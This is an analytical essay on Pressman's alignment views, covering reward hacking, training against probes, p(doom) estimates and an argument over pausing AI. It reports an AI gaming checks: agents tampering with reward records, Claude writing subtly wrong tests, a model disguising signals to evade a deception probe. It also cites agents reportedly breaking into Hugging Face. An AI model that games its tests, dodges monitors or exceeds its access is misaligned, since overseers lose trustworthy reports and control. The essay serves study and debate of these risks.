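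The defence was much weaker than this. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, showed that its randomness and its way of combining layers mostly made good attacks hard to find. They built their attacks against a version that simply averaged the layers, while also averaging out the randomness, and then tested the resulting images on the real classifier. Its accuracy under attack fell from 62 to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 48 to 14 per cent on CIFAR-100. The starting figure for CIFAR-10 is lower than the original because they used the publicly released code. These figures correct an earlier version of their paper, which Fort found had wrongly allowed changes up to ten times too large.

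This undermines Pressman's inference. Zhang and colleagues agree that the attacks often look meaningful, but point out that a classifier can still be easy to fool when they do. A commenter on Pressman's essay similarly argued that vision models' concepts overlap with ours enough to be useful and to survive random noise, but that a small amount of deliberate optimisation exposes the parts that don't overlap. An AI that pursues a goal as hard as it can applies this kind of optimisation pressure.

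Pressman had acknowledged this difficulty in the weave-agent specification, where he wrote that there was no known way to make machine learning secure against adversaries. For an agent's values, he proposed avoiding the problem by training in many small rounds, so that no round takes the model far from the data it learned its concepts from. He compared this to how the brain consolidates memories during sleep. The idea is reasonable, but he reports no experiments with it.

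The growing share of reinforcement learning in training also poses a problem for the argument from convergence. Commenters noted that xAI's Grok 4 reportedly used as much computing for reinforcement learning as for the initial training on text. In reinforcement learning a model trains on its own attempts, so early accidents can reinforce themselves. One commenter quoted an OpenAI employee as saying that repeating reinforcement learning with the same data and a different random seed produces a slightly different personality. Models trained on the same text may therefore become less alike during this stage, which does much to shape what they try to do.

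### Will reward hacking get in the way of useful agents?

While training weave-agent, Pressman spent most of his time fighting reward hacking, which he calls Goodharting. He found that the model's habit of answering "yes" to everything starts as a kind of tic, not a strategy. At first the model just repeats the word "yes" now and then. This slightly raises its score, so training strengthens the tic until the model writes little else. If a developer suppresses the tic early, the model may never develop the full habit, because it no longer has a path of small score increases leading there.

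Pressman calls this a baby gate, meaning that it helps for a while but will not stop an agent that can plan. Such an agent can work out that the easiest way to get a reward is to tamper with whatever records it, however carefully its developers blocked the early tics. Pressman therefore distrusts safety plans that depend on a very capable planner failing to notice such facts.

Pressman wants an agent to learn an aversion to rewards it has not earned, much as people learn to avoid heroin. Most people could get heroin and know it would feel extremely good, but they don't want it because they have learned to fear what it would do to the rest of their lives. The agent would begin with tasks whose results a program can check. On longer tasks, it would also write small tests for each step and give itself small, frequent rewards for passing them. It would get large rewards only when a whole plan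 clearly worked. Other rewards would encourage it to explore and to stop repeating itself. An agent that cheated on its own tests would find that its plans failed, and so learn not to cheat.

This depends on how well the final check works. Suppose a plan has ten steps, the agent gives itself a point for each step it passes, and an outside check adds 50 points if the plan succeeds. The agent has finished nine steps and has a 50 per cent chance of completing the last one honestly. An honest attempt earns an average of 9 + 0.5 × 51 = 34.5 points. If the agent fakes the step, it is sure of ten points and gets the other 50 whenever the check misses the fake. The honest attempt has the higher expected score only if the check catches more than 51 per cent of fakes. If the honest attempt has just a 10 per cent chance of success, the check must catch about 92 per cent. So the scheme gives the least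 protection on hard tasks, where the agent has the most to gain by cheating.

Pressman also has a more general reason for hope. Reward hacking appears early and everywhere, so developers might have to solve it properly before they can build useful general agents. He admits that, in the worst case, developers could get by without a proper solution until the agents were already superintelligent.

A commenter asked why developers couldn't keep adding baby gates, each blocking one trick. Pressman replied with the example of Claude writing subtly wrong tests for its own code. If a person has to check every test, automating the work saves little, so a truly autonomous agent must be able to judge itself honestly.

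Another commenter thought that ordinary engineering could help a lot. One instance of Claude could write the tests and another the code. A program could then insert errors into the code to see how many the tests catch, and a weaker but more trusted model could review the tests. Companies already use similar safeguards with people. For example, they don't let salespeople calculate their own bonuses, but nobody takes this to mean that salespeople can't work independently.

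Events in 2026 mostly favour the commenters. AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, but nobody has solved reward hacking. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) says it has become much worse and more sophisticated as models have grown. The post cites a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and calls such events egregious misalignment.

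Pressman was right that the problem would appear early, but it has not been the barrier he hoped for. He could answer that agents that still need so much checking are not the autonomous ones he had in mind. But if companies can sell agents that sometimes cheat, they have less reason to find a real solution before the agents become far more capable. Separating roles works only if the agents cannot secretly cooperate.

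### Should developers train against a lie detector?

An agent's internal workings might reveal whether it is cheating even when its behaviour can't. An interpretability probe is a simple program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates, for example, whether the model is being deceptive. Developers could use a probe just to monitor a model, or also penalise the model during training whenever the probe flags a problem. Yudkowsky warned in 2022 that such penalties produce partly better thoughts and partly bad thoughts that are harder to detect. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz later called training on interpretability "the most forbidden technique".

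Pressman thinks that whether training against a probe works depends on how easily the model can disguise what the probe looks for without damaging its own thinking, and on how strongly training pushes the model towards the bad behaviour. He would not trust a simple probe to train away resistance to being shut down, because an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay running. But he thinks a deeper method could steer a model away from an inessential bad habit early in training, before it learns to evaluate itself.

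In practice Pressman is close to Yudkowsky. He advises asking people who train against probes why the features the probes detect should hold up better than the misbehaviour, and then yelling at them, because they almost certainly have no answer.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, also agrees with Yudkowsky about language models, but sees an exception in the human brain. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, he notes that people feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering. The brain's reward system must therefore respond to beliefs, much as a probe does. Yet people don't usually escape the feeling by dropping the belief. Byrnes thinks this is because the brain learns beliefs and desires separately, and rewards directly change only the desires.

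Language models have no such division, so this is a proposal for a different kind of AI. Byrnes added in February 2026 that even this version has a loophole. If the system happens to find a deceptive plan that doesn't trigger the alarm, the reward will reinforce its use of that plan.

*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post of March 2026, is more hopeful about language models. It gives the example of 32 attempts at a task, 16 of which an accurate probe flags as reward hacking. Few of the other 16 will be reward hacks that the probe missed, so rewarding them mostly rewards honest work. The post argues against training the model's weights directly to lower the probe's reading. The easiest change would be to shift the internal signal slightly so that the probe no longer detects it, while the cheating continued.

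One commenter replied that the comparison should include what developers lose by training on a probe, and offered a simple model. Suppose that 60 per cent of newly trained models are aligned, 30 per cent are misaligned in a way the probe would catch, and 10 per cent are misaligned in a way it would miss. A company that uses the probe only as a final test, and starts again whenever a model fails, will end up with a misaligned model about 14 per cent of the time (10 in 70). A company that trains on the probe can no longer rely on that test, so it would do better only if the training reduced the share of misaligned models from 40 per cent to below about 14 per cent.

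## How likely does Pressman think AI catastrophe is, and does the calculation hold?

People who worry about AI often express their fears as p(doom), the probability that AI causes catastrophe. Pressman sometimes put his at 12 per cent in private, but he avoided giving a number in public because he thought "doom" covered several outcomes that call for different responses. Twelve per cent is not especially low by recent standards. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent in January 2026.

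Pressman also objects to how people use the number. They treat anyone whose estimate is above 10 per cent as a "doomer" who must support drastic limits on AI. He says that if someone in 1900 had asked him for the chance of doom from the greenhouse effect, he might have said 20 per cent and still opposed a ban on industrial machinery. The example shows that a probability doesn't settle a policy by itself, since the policy has drawbacks too. It is a weaker guide to AI, because greenhouse gases build up over decades, which gives people time to change course, while a superintelligent AI that resisted correction might leave no second chance.

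Pressman thinks the vagueness also stops people from changing their minds, because someone who gives up one fear can move the anxiety to another. His 2025 essay on doom therefore separates seven outcomes:

1. **Existential ennui:** machines become better than people at everything, including friendship, and people feel superfluous.
2. **No utopia:** the long life and abundance that many transhumanists hoped for never arrive, and people go on ageing and dying.
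3. **Cannon fodder:** automated wars kill people faster than shrinking populations can replace them. Pressman calls this his modal scenario, the one he thinks most likely.
4. **A successor species:** AI minds somewhat like ours wipe out humanity and take its place.
5. **A paperclip maximizer:** an AI turns everything into something worthless to humans.
6. **Recipes for ruin:** someone discovers a technology that can destroy civilisation.
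7. **Large-finite damnation:** AI keeps people alive and tortures them.

### War and falling birth rates

Pressman models the cannon fodder scenario on what happened to American horses. About 1.3 million American horses and mules went to the First World War, just as cars were becoming cheap. The number of horses in the United States then fell from about 26.5 million around 1920 to 6.7 million in 2023. The same proportional fall would cut the US population from 340 million to 85 million, roughly what it was in 1906.

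Pressman expects autonomous weapons to cause heavy casualties in countries that already have too few children to replace their people. A government that needs soldiers and workers would normally treat this as an emergency. Once machines can do both jobs more cheaply, it has more reason to invest in them. None of this requires superhuman intelligence, so a treaty against superintelligence would not prevent it.

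This scenario depends mostly on low birth rates, though, and Pressman says they have been falling for 200 years. South Korea has 0.72 births per woman, and a stable population needs about 2.1, so each generation there will be about a third the size of the last. Pressman also says attempts to raise birth rates don't work. If so, it is unclear how much would change if governments stopped trying.

### Are cyberattacks overrated?

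Pressman finds recipes for ruin much more plausible than a paperclip maximizer, and is most afraid of biological ones. Someone might engineer a virus that is both very contagious and very deadly, or release mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) into the sea or onto crops, and nobody can guard every field and forest. Pressman thinks cyberattacks "might be by far the most overrated risk from AI".

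Pressman argues that computer security has improved greatly since the 1970s, although people who deal with break-ins every day may not feel that it has. An attack that takes over an iPhone without the owner touching anything cost about $2 million in 2020 and $5 million in 2025, which suggests that such flaws are getting harder to find. Defenders can run the same AI models as attackers, usually with more computing power, and fix the flaws first. Later, AI could rewrite old code in safer languages. He expected some trouble at first from phishing and carelessly written apps, and very few exploitable flaws after that.

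This argument covers bugs, which a programmer can fix with an update, but not weaknesses in cryptography itself. If a cipher is mathematically weak, every program that uses it is insecure, even if the program is written correctly, and everyone has to switch to another cipher. Switching will not protect messages that attackers have already copied.

Pressman also assumes the defenders will have more computing power. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the attacker had the most computing power.

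### Would AI successors be worth anything?

Pressman sees a large moral difference between a successor species and a paperclip maximizer. To estimate how likely successors are to be worth something, he borrows Yudkowsky's description of a good future, "conscious beings who care about each other who are having fun". He breaks this into smaller questions:

| Would AI successors… | Estimate | Pressman's main reason |
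|---|---|---|
| be conscious? | 80% | Language models already show signs of self-awareness |
| exist as separate minds? | 90% | Developers expect to run many AIs, and distances in space would force them apart |
| care about each other? | 99%, if they want to have fun | Having fun together takes cooperation |
| get bored? | 90% | Agents need some way to stop repeating themselves |
| avoid wireheading, or stimulating their own reward directly? | 80% | Developers will have to solve reward hacking to get useful agents |
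| keep learning? | 90% | Successful agents already set themselves new things to learn |

He then multiplies the estimates:

0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.46

He lowers the result to about one third because the list leaves out other things that matter. He also gave a 50 per cent chance that successors would feel they had a will of their own, but left this out because he doesn't think a valuable future requires it. Including it would halve the unadjusted result to 0.23.

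Some of the estimates look too high. The wireheading figure assumes that reward hacking will block useful agents until somebody solves it, but it has not blocked them so far. If that figure were 50 per cent, the product would fall to 0.29. The boredom estimate is also doubtful. A program that breaks loops does part of what boredom does in people, but as one commenter pointed out, AIs may get similar behavior from different mechanisms, without the by-products that people value. Another commenter thought that a superintelligence that didn't value its own consciousness would eventually get rid of it. Someone replied that intelligence needs awareness of context, so an AI could not simply remove it.

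A commenter also asked whether the factors have to be independent for this multiplication to work. They do, apart from the 99 per cent, which is already conditional. But if the individual estimates are right, the true result must be between about 0.30 and 0.79, however the factors depend on each other. Pressman's one third is inside that range, and he advises taking the numbers "seriously but not literally".

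### The chance of a paperclip maximizer

Pressman takes the argument for a paperclip maximizer seriously and restates it in modern terms. An intelligent agent combines a policy, which proposes actions, with a planner, which searches for sequences of actions that reach a goal. Neither is inherently kind, since a language model learns kindness from its training data and a chess program plans very well without any. A planner that searches hard enough can find unkind actions even when the policy rarely proposes them. The harder it searches, the more it exploits accidental features of how its goal is represented, until the outcome makes no sense to a human.

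He doubts that the first general AIs will turn out like this, partly because different models seem to learn similar concepts. To estimate the chance, he multiplies the probabilities that successors would lack each of the six properties:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0000004

He had previously put the chance below 1 per cent. He thought this figure a little extreme but concluded that the risk was negligible.

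This calculation depends much more than the previous one on the failures being independent. The 0.01 is the chance that successors fail to care about each other, given that they exist and want to have fun. If there are no other minds, failing to care about them is certain, so the factor should be 1 and the product 0.00004, a hundred times higher. That is still tiny, but the other failures could also share a cause. Pressman says that an AI dominated by its planner is less likely to be conscious, and such an AI may also be more likely to cheat on its rewards. If the failures always occurred together, the probability could be as high as 10 per cent on his own estimates.

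Another objection comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Value Is Fragile*, which argues that a future missing any one essential property would be worth almost nothing. If so, the calculation should use the chance that at least one of the six properties fails, rather than the chance that all of them do. That chance is 1 − 0.46 = 0.54, or about two thirds on Pressman's lowered figure. Both figures assume that AI has replaced humanity. If that has a 10 per cent chance of happening, the overall chance of an almost worthless future is about 5 to 7 per cent. The commenter who made this objection did not fully accept its premise, and thought that even endless copies of one blissful moment would be better than nothing.

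The most damaging objection is that a paperclip maximizer could have all six properties. It could be conscious, work with copies of itself, avoid loops, keep learning and insist on real paperclips instead of a hacked reward counter, and it would still turn the world into paperclips. Pressman comes close to conceding this when he accepts that convergence reveals little about goals. The product therefore doesn't measure the chance of a paperclip maximizer. Any case for a figure below 1 per cent has to rest on evidence about how training shapes goals, and that evidence is mixed.

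### The two buttons

Pressman uses the difference between a successor species and a paperclip maximizer to argue against a long pause in AI development. He asks the reader to choose between two buttons. The first button is a 30-year pause, with a 15 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95 per cent of people. After such a war, the survivors never industrialise again because the easily reached fossil fuels are gone. The second is building AI, with a 10 per cent chance that a murderous successor species kills everyone and then settles the universe, creating a future worth 70 per cent of a human one.

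If a full human future is worth 1 and the future after a nuclear war is worth about 0, the expected values are

pause = 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85

build = 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.7 = 0.97

Counting the war as 0 is reasonable on this scale, because Pressman estimates that the survivors' descendants would live 5.8 × 10¹⁴ years in total, compared with at least 10³⁴ in a future that uses the universe well.

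One commenter thought 70 per cent was at least ten times too high, because human values often need many things at once. For example, successors might share all our values except happiness, and fill the universe with lives that are interesting and meaningful but constantly miserable. Pressman replies in the essay that our own descendants will also drift away from us, as we have from the people of 1500. But on his numbers this dispute hardly matters, because building comes out ahead as long as 10 per cent is less than 15 per cent. A successor worth 7 per cent gives building a value of 0.91, and a worthless one still gives 0.90.

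This makes it odd that Pressman would press the pause button if the alternative created a paperclip maximizer. The pause would be the better choice only if the paperclip future were worth less than −0.5, meaning it was more than half as bad as a full human future is good. Perhaps he is comparing only the bad outcomes. A small human population is better than paperclips, and he thinks a successor civilisation is better than a small human population. But that comparison ignores how likely each outcome is.

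The choice therefore depends on the probabilities, and the buttons leave out parts of both options. Nuclear war could also break out while companies are building AI, and Pressman's most likely scenario involves such wars. If the 15 per cent is spread evenly over the 30 years, and developers need ten years to build an AI that would end the danger, war has about a 5 per cent chance of coming first. With a worthless successor, building is then worth about 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.85, the same as pausing. But a pause only postpones the danger from AI, and some of it would probably remain afterwards.

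The risk of a takeover could also be much higher than 10 per cent. *The current bottleneck is political will* cites tentative estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who put the risk at about 45 per cent if the world carries on roughly as it is, and about 7 per cent with a strong international agreement and a slowdown. If the slowdown also carries Pressman's 15 per cent risk of war, and a successor is worthless, slowing down is worth 0.85 × 0.93 = 0.79, against 0.55 for carrying on. If a successor is worth 70 per cent, carrying on comes out slightly ahead, at 0.87 to 0.83. So if a takeover is likely, the choice depends on how much the successor is worth. *The current bottleneck is political will* also notes that Greenblatt has since said the reduction in risk would be smaller.

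### "Humanism is dead"

Pressman has another reason not to wait. He thinks the humane values of the past 300 years spread largely because ordinary people were useful to those in power. Republican France could field more motivated men with guns than its rivals, so other states had to imitate it. He expects drones and automated factories to end that advantage, and rights and sympathy to decline with it. "Humanism is dead", he writes, and he predicts that people will increasingly commit atrocities against each other. He would therefore prefer humanity to move to advanced AI soon, while its values are still unusually good.

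Commenters disputed the history, citing Athens, which had democracy without guns, and Canada, which got it without a revolution. Another commenter pointed out that if humanism is already dying, the cause can't be that workers are useless, because employers still need them.

Pressman's argument for building AI quickly also has a problem, because it works only if humane values get into the AI before its owners stop needing everyone else. One commenter asked why AI built now would have humanist values at all, when a handful of companies control it and can align it to whatever they want. If automation makes ordinary people powerless, building AI faster makes that happen sooner.

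### The case for a pause

The usual case for a pause doesn't require believing that doom is likely. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that it is hard to be more than 90 per cent sure that a race to superintelligence will end well, which leaves at least a 10 per cent chance of ruin. The philosopher Will MacAskill answered that the book claims much more. He also said he knew of nobody who put the chance of ruin at 10 per cent and thought a global moratorium was the only viable way to reduce it.

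Zvi Mowshowitz comes close to the first half of that position. In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he discusses a reviewer who puts the risk at 10 to 20 per cent, and says that if he shared that estimate, he would want to hold off building for a while, provided there were a way to do it. Pressman's 12 per cent falls within that range, which suggests that much of their disagreement is about the downsides of a pause.

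### Pressman's review of the book

The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. Pressman gives the book's full title once at the start of his review, then shortens it because he resents what he sees as Soares's trick to make people repeat the thesis.

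Even so, the review is fairly friendly. Pressman agrees with most of the book's individual statements and emphatically agrees that AI companies are not serious about alignment. He thinks the field is in an "alignment winter", in which many people wrongly believe the problem is solved. He had expected to hate the book, but found that it drops most of the rhetoric he blames for the winter. He calls the book "okay" but rejects its overall thesis because he thinks alignment is easier than Yudkowsky and Soares believe.

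His other main complaint is about style. The book uses parables, and Pressman thinks a warning about an urgent threat "does not begin with Once Upon a Time". He later added that the book reads like a series of disconnected vignettes that keep stopping to answer imagined objections. One commenter replied that answering objections along the way makes an argument stronger. Pressman agreed that this subject requires doing so, but said it made the book harder to follow.

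Mowshowitz thought Pressman overstated his case and presented it in a "hostile and esoteric manner". In particular, he disputed Pressman's claim that researchers had solved the problem of loading human values into a machine. But he saw something important in the argument, and for related reasons he thinks alignment is somewhat easier than the book suggests. He added that things look grim even if Pressman is entirely right, since Pressman also thinks developers are on course to fail.

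Pressman denied being hostile and said he had mostly not written his case down because it relies on many beliefs that he can't readily prove. One, which he finds obvious, is that people don't reliably extend their values to unfamiliar situations. He infers that it would be unsafe to copy a human mind into a computer and let it judge a superintelligence's decisions. A commenter who favours such copies disagreed, arguing that people work out their values when they meet a new situation and that a copied mind could do the same.

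In the same discussion he made the more modest claim that researchers now have a reasonable way to approach the problem of representing human values, which he is inclined to call close to 50 per cent of the way to alignment. He says even 5 per cent would be encouraging, because people make no progress on impossible problems. That is a good reason to keep working, but it doesn't show that the rest will be equally easy, or that anyone will finish it in time.

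It also makes him suspicious of plans that put off the hard part. His main example is OpenAI's Superalignment project, which aimed to have AI systems do alignment research, and to a lesser extent he includes the campaign group PauseAI. He complains that such plans produce no partial solutions along the way. Supporters of a pause could answer that alignment research would continue and have more time. But Pressman thinks that perhaps 70 per cent of alignment research overlaps with work that makes AI more capable, so a pause strict enough to stop capabilities work would also stop much alignment research.
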